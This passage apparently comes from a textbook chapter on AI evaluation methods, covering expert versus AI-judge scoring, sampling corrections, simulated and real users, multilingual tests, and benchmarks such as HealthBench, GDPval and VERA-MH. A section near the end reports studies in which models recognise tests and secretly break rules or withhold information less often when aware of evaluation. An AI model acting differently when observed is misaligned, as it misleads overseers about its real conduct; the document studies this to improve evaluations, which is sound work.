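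Experts could also score a larger share of the answers in groups where their verdicts vary more. If they accept nearly everything in one group, a few scores are enough, but a group they accept half the time needs many more. The best number for each group is proportional to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its expert scores. Kim gives a similar rule for cases where the judge is more reliable on some subjects than others. In her example, two subjects have 500 answers each, and ρ² is 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. Matching the precision of 200 expert scores then requires 33 scores on the first subject and 61 on the second, or 94 in total. That is about 7 percent fewer than the 101 or so that her formula gives for sampling both subjects equally. She finds that the reduction reaches 12.9 percent when the judge's reliability differs more between subjects.

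But nobody knows the experts' standard deviations in advance. Liu and colleagues estimated them from the judge's own confidence, with very uneven results. The squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, in one case by half, but for one of the others it rose by 72 percent. The judge had rated the answers in that system's top group as almost certainly supported, so the rule cut the group's sample from 25 to 5, but people had found only 77 percent of the group's answers supported. An overconfident judge therefore leads experts to check fewer of the answers that most need checking.

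Estimating each system's score more accurately did not always make it easier to choose between systems. With 250 human scores per system, sampling in proportion to group size identified the best of the 19 systems 99.1 percent of the time. Sampling by the judge's confidence did so 97.2 percent of the time, although it estimated most systems' scores more accurately. A comparison depends on the difference between two estimates, so errors that affect both systems in the same way cancel out. When people score different answers for each system, less of the error may cancel.

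### Adaptive and active sampling

Some methods decide separately for each answer whether to send it to an expert. Angelopoulos and colleagues send each answer with a probability that rises with the judge's expected error on it. They weight the correction by one divided by that probability, so a correction that had a 10 percent chance of being observed counts ten times. This keeps the estimate unbiased as long as every answer has some known chance of selection. If the evaluator never sends answers with low expected error, no weighting can account for the judge's mistakes on them.

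Angelopoulos and colleagues reached a typical error of 5 points on Chatbot Arena comparisons with about 40 percent of the usual budget. But the expensive rater was a panel of Gemini 1.5 Flash verdicts, and the cheap one was a smaller model trained to predict them. One AI model can probably predict another's verdicts more easily than an expert's, so the result is weak evidence of how much expert work the method would save. On question answering with human scores, combining the two kinds of rater also beat using people alone, but actively choosing which answers people scored was only slightly better than choosing them at random. A version given the judge's true errors often did much better, so the main weakness seems to be how well the judge can estimate its own errors.

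Liu and colleagues compared active methods with the simple grouped sample. One recent method beat random selection within its own procedure for 18 of the 19 question-answering systems, but beat the grouped sample for only four. It also kept to its budget only on average, exceeding it in about 48 percent of runs. Active methods may therefore be less useful to an evaluator who already groups answers by judge score than published comparisons with random selection suggest.

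An evaluator can instead run a small pilot to find the groups where experts disagree with the judge, and plan the rest of the sample accordingly. Liu and colleagues got their best results by averaging sample sizes based on the pilot with sizes based on the judge's confidence. This lowered the squared error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the judge's confidence alone. But the usual 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 88 to 94 percent of the time, and 75 to 91 percent of the time with sizes based on the pilot alone.

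One reason is that the pilot scores affect how much weight they receive. If the first few scores in a group happen to match the judge's, the group receives few further scores, and those first scores influence its average more than they should. Small samples also make the margin of error unreliable, because a few scores can be identical even if scores across the whole group would vary a lot. An evaluator who needs a trustworthy margin of error should therefore fix the sample sizes in advance, or test the interval method on data that people have fully scored.

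Public leaderboards already collect votes adaptively, for example by concentrating on new models or on models that are close together, but their rankings can still be very uncertain. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that in October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard could plausibly have ranked anywhere from 1st to 29th. Their method combines such votes with an AI judge's predictions and reduced costs by up to 53 percent in experiments on artificial data. They also prove that if the judge is imperfect, the leaderboard has to keep choosing some comparisons at random, although a better judge reduces the amount of random sampling needed.

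### Errors that no correction repairs

All these methods correct an average but not the individual scores. In the chatbot example, 9,900 answers still have only the judge's verdict, and knowing that the judge scores 6 points too high overall does not show which answers it wrongly passed.

Rare failures remain hard to count. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge flags 200 answers, including 15 of the dangerous ones. Experts can check all 200 and find the 15. If they also check a random 300 of the other 9,800, they have an 86 percent chance of finding none of the remaining five. If they find none, they can rule out only a failure rate above about 1 percent among the unflagged answers, which would allow for nearly 100 dangerous ones. The judge greatly reduces the expert work needed to find the kinds of failure it can detect, but it hardly helps to show that there are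 no others.

A correction for one model may also be wrong for another, since judges score some models more leniently than others. Dorner and colleagues therefore estimate the bias separately for each model, which multiplies the expert work by the number of models. Testing ten models at ρ² = 0.5 and the precision in the table would take about 1,040 expert scores and cost $5,460. Reusing last year's correction would be cheaper, but the judge may make different mistakes on answers in a new style. Chen and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

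Experts can only correct scores on the tasks they are given. If a medical benchmark contains only textbook questions, the corrected average describes performance only on those questions. The correction also cannot detect that experts are scoring the wrong thing, because Kim's method, like the others, treats their scores as the truth. If a therapy rubric covered only warmth, the method would bring the judge's average into line with the experts' warmth scores. Before paying for a larger sample, it may be better to have experts revise the tasks and the rubric.

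## Whether results hold for other users, languages and settings

Even a score that experts have corrected may not hold for different people, in another language or inside another product. Adding tasks narrows the margin of error for the setting tested, but a precise result for one setting can still predict results in other settings poorly.

### Large tests in one setting

Generalisability theory, the method of Cronbach and colleagues that earlier separated errors due to tasks from errors due to judges, can treat settings in the same way. Suppose an evaluator tests several AI systems in n_s settings, with n_i items (tasks or questions) in each. The share of the variation in average scores that reflects lasting differences between systems is

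G = σ²_p/(σ²_p + σ²_ps/n_s + σ²_pi/(n_s·n_i)).

Here σ²_p is the variance between systems in their average performance over all the settings of interest. The term σ²_ps measures how much their relative strengths change from one setting to another, as when one assistant does unusually well with airline customers and badly with patients. The term σ²_pi measures how much their relative strengths change from one item to another within a setting, and also includes random noise.

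As an invented example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the three variances are 0.010, 0.010 and 0.100. The table shows G for four designs and the typical error in a system's score relative to other systems.

| Settings | Items in each | Items in total | G | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 0.44 | 11 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 10 points |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 0.80 | 5 points |
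| 20 | 10 | 200 | 0.91 | 3 points |

An evaluator who tests 1,000 items in one setting would probably report a standard error of about 1 point, because √(0.100/1,000) is 0.01. That figure is right for the setting tested, but a system's standing in one setting typically differs by 10 points from its standing across all settings, and more items from the same setting can't reveal the difference. Testing a total of 200 items across five settings would halve the error in estimating the system's standing across all settings.

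New settings usually cost more than new items because they require recruiting users, translating material or connecting another piece of software. If a setting costs c_s to prepare and an item costs c_i, the best number of items per setting is √((σ²_pi/σ²_ps)·(c_s/c_i)), by the same reasoning as for experts and answers. With the variances above, this is about 32 items per setting if a setting costs $5,000 and an item costs $50, and about three if both cost $50.

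The formula treats the tested settings as a random sample of those the claim covers. Five airlines count as five settings for a claim about airlines, but as little more than one for a claim about customer service in general.

Evaluators can account for some differences between a test and real use without running a new test. *Intervention*, another chapter of the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook, distinguishes a change in the mix of tasks from a change in how the system handles a given task. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones right. On a benchmark with 80 percent easy questions, it scores 88 percent. If only 30 percent of a company's questions are easy, the evaluator can reweight the same results and predict a score of 70.5 percent. But if the company's customers leave out details that the benchmark questions included, the 95 and 60 percent may no longer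 apply. If they don't, the evaluator has to collect new data, because reweighting can't correct the old results.

### Safety scores in different harnesses

A recent application of the theory to language models shows how hard it can be to estimate G. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored evaluations. The estimate of G for a combined safety score was 0.251, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 0.879. The combined score might therefore reflect no lasting differences between models, or it might be quite reliable.

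Tens of thousands of answers could not narrow this interval much, because the variance between systems has to be estimated from a handful of systems. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) notes the same problem in a study of AI judges. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a decision to deploy a model on a single combined safety score. The result supports that advice, though it doesn't show that such a score is worthless.

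Averaged over all models and benchmarks, two of the three harnesses changed the score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts for several model calls and combines the answers, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a benchmark of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaging these two changes gives a rise of only one point, which hides the harness's large effect on each model.

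Map-reduce also changed the test itself, because it usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. Most of the model calls therefore contained an open question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching the same items between multiple choice and open answers moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the models' behaviour may have changed less than the scores did. Since real users seldom supply answer options, some of the 7.3-point loss may not occur in a product.

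Evaluators can look for such effects before they pay for a full test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot across the factors that vary in deployment, then calculating which factor to spend the rest of the budget on. If the goal is to compare systems, the pilot must include several systems as well as several settings, because evaluators cannot tell from one system whether a setting affects systems differently.

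### People using the model

Most benchmarks give the model a complete question, but a person using the model may describe the problem badly, ignore a correct answer or notice a wrong one. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured these effects with 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. It recorded how people did alone, how two models did alone, and how people did when they could chat with one of the models. The 650 participants in the main study each received $5 plus 10 cents per correct answer, so base pay totalled only $3,250.

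Chang and colleagues compared a model's scores on a multiple-choice benchmark with the scores of people using the model. When the model could reply only with a letter, as is usual for such benchmarks, the scores differed by 21 points on average. Letting the model answer freely reduced the difference to 10 points, but its accuracy on a question still correlated at only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. The researchers calculate that the correlation would have been at least 0.88 if the two accuracies had really been the same.

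The gap between the models was also smaller when people used them. Working alone and answering freely, GPT-4o beat the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B by 25 points. The gap was 9 points when people went straight to the chatbot and 5 when they first tried the question themselves. People sometimes caught the weaker model's mistakes, and sometimes gave the stronger model less information than the benchmark did. A company that pays extra for the stronger model may therefore gain less than the benchmark suggests. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting missing information from users.

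A randomised study of medical advice found a larger loss. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose a response, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

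| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using the models did no better than the control group on either measure. In the conversations, some left out important symptoms, and others did not take up a relevant condition the model had mentioned. The models' near-perfect score on naming conditions was therefore sound evidence of their knowledge but very poor evidence of whether they would help the public.

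The study also tested language models playing the patients, as a cheap substitute for real people. These simulated users named a relevant condition about 61 percent of the time, and their results did not predict where real people would fail. An evaluator who relied on them would have seen part of the problem but seriously underestimated it.

People with training may benefit more from the same kind of help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without one. The students probably knew which findings to give the model and could judge its reply. But the two studies used different cases and models, so training may not explain all of the difference between their results.

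The format of a test also matters for medical products. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, recommended too little urgency in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8 percent of cases suitable for home care. A follow-up, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of such failures to the test's setup. Artificial tests can therefore make a system look worse than it is in use, as well as better.

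### Simulated users

Simulated users are attractive because they cost little and can run without breaks. On TAU-bench, the customer-service test described earlier, a language model plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared the results from 31 simulated users with those from 451 people, who worked through the same 165 tasks with the same agent.

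The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable ones. The simulated customers were easier to serve. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 percent of its messages were polite and 1 percent were short, compared with 15 percent and 29 percent for people. Simulators also tended to give names, addresses and order numbers at once, so the agent had less need to ask for them.

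Stronger models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues tried to improve one simulator by describing in its instructions how real customers behave. Some features became more humanlike, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The experiment covered only 50 tasks, so better instructions might still work.

Participants also judged whether the agent had completed the task. They considered 70.6 percent of the conversations that TAU-bench scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. Some of this disagreement probably comes from the known faults in TAU-bench's tasks. Customers also can't see the company's database, so they may believe that an agent has changed a booking correctly when it hasn't. Their verdicts therefore measure satisfaction better than accuracy.

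Simulated users may represent some groups better than others. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete TAU-bench's retail tasks in English, with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six agent success rates with simulated users, from 0 to 100 percent, so the simulated average was 50 percent by design.

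Among American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulated average was therefore almost exactly right for the first group but 11 points too high for the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was 19 points, although only 22 of them were Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Differences between the countries were smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

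The match for the first group was partly luck, because errors on different tasks cancelled out. American participants succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on tasks where simulated users had failed all five attempts, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks where simulated users had succeeded in three of five. Some of the difference at the extremes is expected, since five failures in a row may be partly bad luck. The same agent's success rate on the full set of retail tasks also varied from 67.0 to 75.9 percent depending on which model played the customer.

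Other work is more encouraging. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared simulated and real users in mathematics tutoring and document writing, using 909 human-annotated conversations. Simulators given a profile of each user's background and writing style reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human ratings of the assistants. In ChatBench, training a simulator on real conversations raised its correlation with people's accuracy on new questions by 0.22 to 0.26. Both improvements require data from real users, so part of the cost that simulation was meant to avoid remains as a fixed cost.

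Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks in each area. If evaluators choose those tasks at random, they can apply the correction from the previous section, with simulated outcomes as the cheap scores and human outcomes as the expensive ones. The corrected average would describe results for people like those who took part. If they all spoke the same dialect, it could still be off by 11 points for speakers of another.

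### A laboratory trial with novices

The difference between what a model can answer and what people can do with its help also matters for dangerous abilities. Developers and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons, and they often test models with written questions about laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by randomly assigning 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models.

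Participants had eight weeks to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether they completed the three core tasks. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four of 77 people (5.2 percent) succeeded in the group with language models, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

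These numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned the study around success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent, much higher than those they observed. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent would require about 320 people in each group, or four times as many people in total as the study had.

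Other outcomes favoured the language models. In the group with models, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis devised afterwards that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The evidence fits a modest benefit better than none, and it makes a very large one unlikely for these users and models.

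Leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge, and Hong and colleagues chose the models for the trial partly based on such scores. The trial's results are compatible with the scores because the trial measured something different. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice has to know what to ask and recognise a wrong reply. Forty percent of the people with access to language models never uploaded an image to them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how much a model helps a beginner, though people with more practice might get more help from the same model.

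The trial was slow and expensive. Participants attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 laboratory hours in total. The trial ended in August 2025 and the results appeared in February 2026, so they cover models released by the summer of 2025. A government assessing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 would have had evidence about models more than a year older. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

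For a fast-moving risk, a trial like this is more useful for checking what benchmarks miss than for deciding on each new model. It could also suggest better low-cost measures. For example, counting completed steps uses information from every participant, while the main outcome depended on nine successes.

### Translated and locally written tests

Translation is the cheapest way to take a test into another language, because the questions have already been written and checked. Suppose an expert-written question costs $500 and a careful translation costs $20. A test of 500 English questions costs $250,000, and translating it into nine other languages adds $90,000. Writing 500 new questions in each of those languages instead would add $2.25 million.

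But a translated test keeps the subject matter of the original. For *Global MMLU*, Singh and colleagues (2024) had people review a sample of questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU and found that 28 percent required culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9 percent concerned North America or Europe. A model could do well on such a test in Swahili and still know little about Kenyan law or schools. Models' rankings also changed depending on whether the test included the culturally specific questions.

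Taking questions from local exams costs less than commissioning new ones. For *INCLUDE*, Romanou and colleagues (2024) collected about 197,000 questions and answers from such exams in 44 languages. These questions are closer to what people in each place need to know, but they carry the usual risks of reusing exam questions.

Whether translated or locally written questions make the better test depends on the claim. Translated questions support comparisons between languages, because the model gets the same problem in each. If it refuses a dangerous request in English but complies with a good Telugu translation, language is the likely cause. With locally written tests, a lower score in Telugu could mean that the Telugu questions were harder. But only locally written questions show whether the model can handle what Telugu speakers actually ask about.

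An evaluator who needs a claim about many languages can write fewer than 500 questions for each. Fifty local questions in each of ten languages cost the same $250,000 as the original English test. If models' relative strengths vary a lot between languages, the smaller sets will give the better overall comparison, as in the example with five settings, but they won't give a precise score for any one language.

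*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports a joint exercise, led by Singapore, in which national AI safety institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Both the strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge that assessed the responses varied between languages. An apparent difference in safety may therefore come partly from the judge, so evaluators need people who can check its verdicts in each language. The institutes also found that prompts had to make sense in the local culture, so literal translation was not enough.

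The institutes' network has since agreed that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute. The summary does not specify how many languages are enough.

Covering several languages also does not by itself make a test reliable. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined a multilingual benchmark in which three people rated the emojis that models chose to express the feeling of a sentence. The G coefficient was only 0.336, and removing one rater could move Claude 3 Haiku from third place to first or eighth. The analysis covered only variation across sentences and raters, so it does not show how much the ranking would change between languages.

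### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail to represent real use because the model detects that it is being tested. This matters for tests of whether a model deceives users or breaks rules, because a model that behaves better when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is. It matters little for tests of whether a model can solve an equation.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and records of conversations. Given one record of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings would correctly identify the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent by chance. Many test questions are easy to spot because people rarely ask a chatbot a four-option exam question in ordinary life, so a model need not suspect anything about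 the evaluator's purpose to recognise them. Models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests of chat, and a rule-breaking model could do the most harm when acting as an agent.

Models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Making models more aware that they were being evaluated reduced covert actions, and making them less aware increased them. These experiments used models from 2025. Newer models may recognise tests more easily, so evaluators cannot assume that a scenario that fooled an older model will fool its successor.

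If a model breaks rules less often when it recognises a test, evaluations will systematically underestimate how often it breaks them in real use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5 percent of cases when it takes a situation to be real and 1 percent when it recognises a test. If it recognises three-quarters of the test scenarios, the evaluator will measure 2 percent (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5). Testing more scenarios would not correct this error. Excluding scenarios where the model mentions a test may help, but the model can recognise a test without saying so.

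More realistic tests reduce the error but cost more. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to use the same access as customers and to reproduce the product's tools, filters and stored memory, without touching live systems. Real conversations would be even more convincing, but the evaluator has to remove or protect the private information in them. The expense seems worthwhile for tests of deception and rule-breaking, but realism would add little to a test of arithmetic.

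### Testing a product or testing a model

The results so far favour testing a particular product with the people who will use it. Singapore's AI safety institute makes the same case from experience with products built on language models. A model that tends to invent facts may give a false historical date in a general benchmark, but as a customer-service chatbot it may invent a refund policy, and an agent could pay the refund. The institute recommends, for example, testing a medical documentation system on summaries of consultations rather than exam questions.

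The main disadvantage of testing one product in one setting is that few others can use the result. If a broad benchmark costs $250,000 to build and 500 organisations rely on it, each organisation's share is $500. A $30,000 test of one hospital's product costs that hospital 60 times as much, and the hospital may have to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model or its instructions. The test also requires clinicians to write tasks and check answers. Singapore AISI acknowledges that results from such tests are hard to compare across products, and calls for shared reporting standards.

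A small test can still be worth the money. A buyer can use public benchmarks to rule out weak models, then try the remaining products on a few dozen cases that represent its own work. The buyer does not need a precise score on every ability, since it only has to choose between two or three products and find any failure it could not tolerate. Testing a few dozen cases will miss rare failures, so a product that could injure someone needs a larger test and monitoring after release.

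Broad tests of a model are better when the claim covers products that nobody has built yet. A company that releases a model to thousands of developers cannot test every product. Safe behaviour in one chatbot does not show that the underlying model is safe, because someone else could give the model different tools or remove the chatbot's filters. Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities therefore need to find out what the model can do in a strong harness, even if no current product uses one. The national institutes agree that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but UK AISI reports that the institutes have not settled on how to do this.

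Neither kind of test covers effects that take months to appear. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks measure a system's immediate output, while the public also cares about how AI changes people's habits and jobs. It recommends field tests, in which evaluators observe regular use. The paper does not measure how much benchmarks miss, and field tests would be slower than the trial by Hong and colleagues if the effects take years. A school might reasonably use a short test to choose a tutoring product, but only a long study could show whether its pupils learn more.

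## How evaluation designers divide work between automation and experts

Few evaluators can afford experts at every step, so they have to decide where expert time matters most. Some pay experts once to write tasks and scoring criteria, then automate every later run. Others automate the conversations as well as the scoring and ask experts to check the results. Evaluators of dangerous abilities can also use cheap tests to decide which models need expensive ones.

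### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria once

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, puts nearly all the expert work at the start. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health professional, with 48,562 scoring criteria written by physicians. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed over the course of a year. They tailored most of the criteria to individual conversations. If a user describes chest pain, for example, a criterion might award points for telling them to call an ambulance.

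The model being tested writes the next reply in each conversation. GPT-4.1 then judges the reply against each criterion in a separate call, and a program divides the points earned by the maximum possible.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 3,474 of the conversations to test the AI summaries in Google's search results, with about 12 criteria per conversation. At that rate, testing one model on all 5,000 conversations would take about 59,000 verdicts. At Saha and colleagues' illustrative prices, these would cost about $590 from an AI judge and nearly $300,000 from physicians.

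OpenAI checked the judge against physicians, who had given 60,896 grades to 29,511 replies. It measured agreement with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

For the verdict "met", P is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the physicians shared, and R is the share of the physicians' "met" verdicts that the judge shared. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for random guessing when the two verdicts are equally common. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on 3,000 of the graded replies and got 0.707. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians agreed with one another about as often as the judge agreed with them.

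OpenAI's check covered only 34 criteria, all of which apply to many conversations. Of the 41,180 criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* used, 85 percent applied to only one conversation. Most of a HealthBench score therefore depends on criteria of a kind that the check did not cover, and GPT-4.1 may judge these better or worse than the general ones.

A fixed list of criteria also misses errors that its writers did not foresee. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) took answers by OpenAI's model o3, had another model insert errors, and compared the HealthBench scores of the two versions. For each of three AI judges from different companies, the most common result was a tie. All three gave the same verdict (better, worse or tied) on only 37.7 percent of the pairs. That figure exaggerates how much the judges disagree about quality, because a different verdict on a single criterion is enough to break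 a tie. But the ties are worrying, since a patient could act on an invented fact that doesn't lower the model's score.

Changing the judge can also change the ranking of models. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, scored 11 models with GPT-5.1 and with a judge trained to match physicians. GPT-5.1 gave every model a lower score, and the two judges agreed on only two of the top three. OpenAI's later HealthBench Professional, whose recommended judge is GPT-5.4, therefore needs its own check against physicians. It is also harder, because the 525 examples physicians kept from 15,079 candidates deliberately include more difficult cases than usual. At least three physicians reviewed each example. A low score may be a poor guide to how a model handles routine questions.

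A HealthBench score is good evidence of whether a model's reply contains what physicians think it should. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, the researcher Shah calls scoring against physicians' criteria a very good method. But the conversations are written in advance, so HealthBench does not test whether the model would obtain missing symptoms from a real patient, or whether the patient would follow its advice.

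### GDPval: professionals compare finished work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, tests whether models can produce the kind of work that professionals deliver to clients and managers. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished work, such as a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Each task went through five human reviews on average. At median wages, the work in the tasks would cost about $517,000, not including the reviews.

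Another professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with the original, without being told which is which. On the 220 tasks OpenAI has published, one comparison took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three people judge each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly $170,000 and 3,600 hours. The real cost could be lower, because the 109 minutes covers only the first time someone judged a particular task, or higher, because experienced professionals earn more than the median.

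For this price, GDPval measures qualities that nobody had to list in advance. The professionals considered layout, style and relevance as well as correctness, and explained their choices. Their explanations showed that GPT-5 lost mainly because of poor formatting, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost most often because it had not followed the instructions. Some professionals may have guessed which work came from a model, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

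A win rate does not show how bad the losses are, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's losing work. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and roughly 3 percent were "catastrophic". In another 23 percent, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. A company that wants to use a model without checking its work should care more about the catastrophic 3 percent than about the win rate.

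To make GDPval cheaper, OpenAI built an automated grader from GPT-5. Scoring a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, Patwardhan and colleagues define agreement between a human score H and an automated score A as the average of

1 − |H − A|.

The grader agreed with professionals 65.7 percent of the time, and professionals agreed with one another 70.8 percent of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree 50 percent of the time if wins and losses were equally common and there were no ties. On that assumption, the professionals were 21 points above chance and the grader was 16, so the 5-point difference is about a quarter of the professionals' agreement above chance.

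The grader's average agreement with professionals also covers large differences between models. Agreement was lower for capable OpenAI models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to the tendency of models to favour their own answers, and highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. The grader is therefore least reliable for some of the comparisons developers care about most. It also could not properly grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for reasons such as having no internet access or being able to run only Python. Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider the grader a full substitute for human comparison, which they still recommend.

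Other researchers have replaced the professionals with AI judges anyway. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to judge GDPval tasks, gave it a rubric for each task, and balanced the order of the two pieces of work. Its verdicts and those of two other AI judges agreed 72.3 to 77.2 percent of the time. The judges were fairly consistent with one another, but these figures don't measure how often they agree with professionals.

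GDPval supports claims about self-contained computer work with clear instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42 percent of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out the context for itself, as employees often do. The published set has only five tasks per occupation, so it is much better evidence about office work in general than about a single occupation such as accountancy or nursing.

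### VERA-MH: automated conversations and scoring

Neither HealthBench nor GDPval tests a long conversation that changes in response to what the model says. VERA-MH does, by automating the user as well as the scoring. Spring Health, a mental-health company, developed it to test how chatbots respond to people who may be suicidal. Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, describe the current procedure:

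1. A language model plays a user with one of 100 personas. Clinicians chose the mix of suicide risk (30 percent high, 30 percent medium, 30 percent low and 10 percent none) and checked the final list.
2. The simulated user talks to the chatbot for up to 30 turns. Each persona has two conversations.
3. An AI judge reads the conversation and answers up to 35 questions, one at a time. Most need a yes or no, such as whether the chatbot failed to do something important.
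4. A program converts the answers into a rating on each of five dimensions, then reports how often the chatbot received each rating.

The dimensions are whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human help, is supportive, and respects the limits of an AI system. The possible ratings on each dimension are best practice, suboptimal with low potential for harm, potentially very harmful, and "not relevant", which is mainly for conversations without any risk.

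The questions on each dimension start with the most serious failures, and the judge moves to the next dimension as soon as it finds a failure. A developer can so see which failure led to a bad rating, but not any less serious ones. In an early version, the judge received the whole rubric at once and returned only ratings, which were hard to explain.

Belli and colleagues estimate that testing one provider's chatbot cost about $220 in May 2026. If a clinician needed 20 minutes to rate each conversation, three clinicians would spend a combined 200 hours rating the same 200 conversations.

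### What the clinicians checked

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, compared GPT-4o as judge with six clinicians on an earlier version of VERA-MH. They generated 90 conversations from ten user profiles and three chatbots. Three clinicians independently rated every conversation on a form with 30 specific items. The clinicians' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, and GPT-4o's agreement with their majority verdict was 0.81.

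A majority verdict is easier to agree with than one person's rating because it is less noisy, so the higher figure does not mean that the judge was better than a clinician. When Bentley and colleagues counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, agreement was 0.76, about the same as without it, so the judge behaved much like another clinician with the same training.

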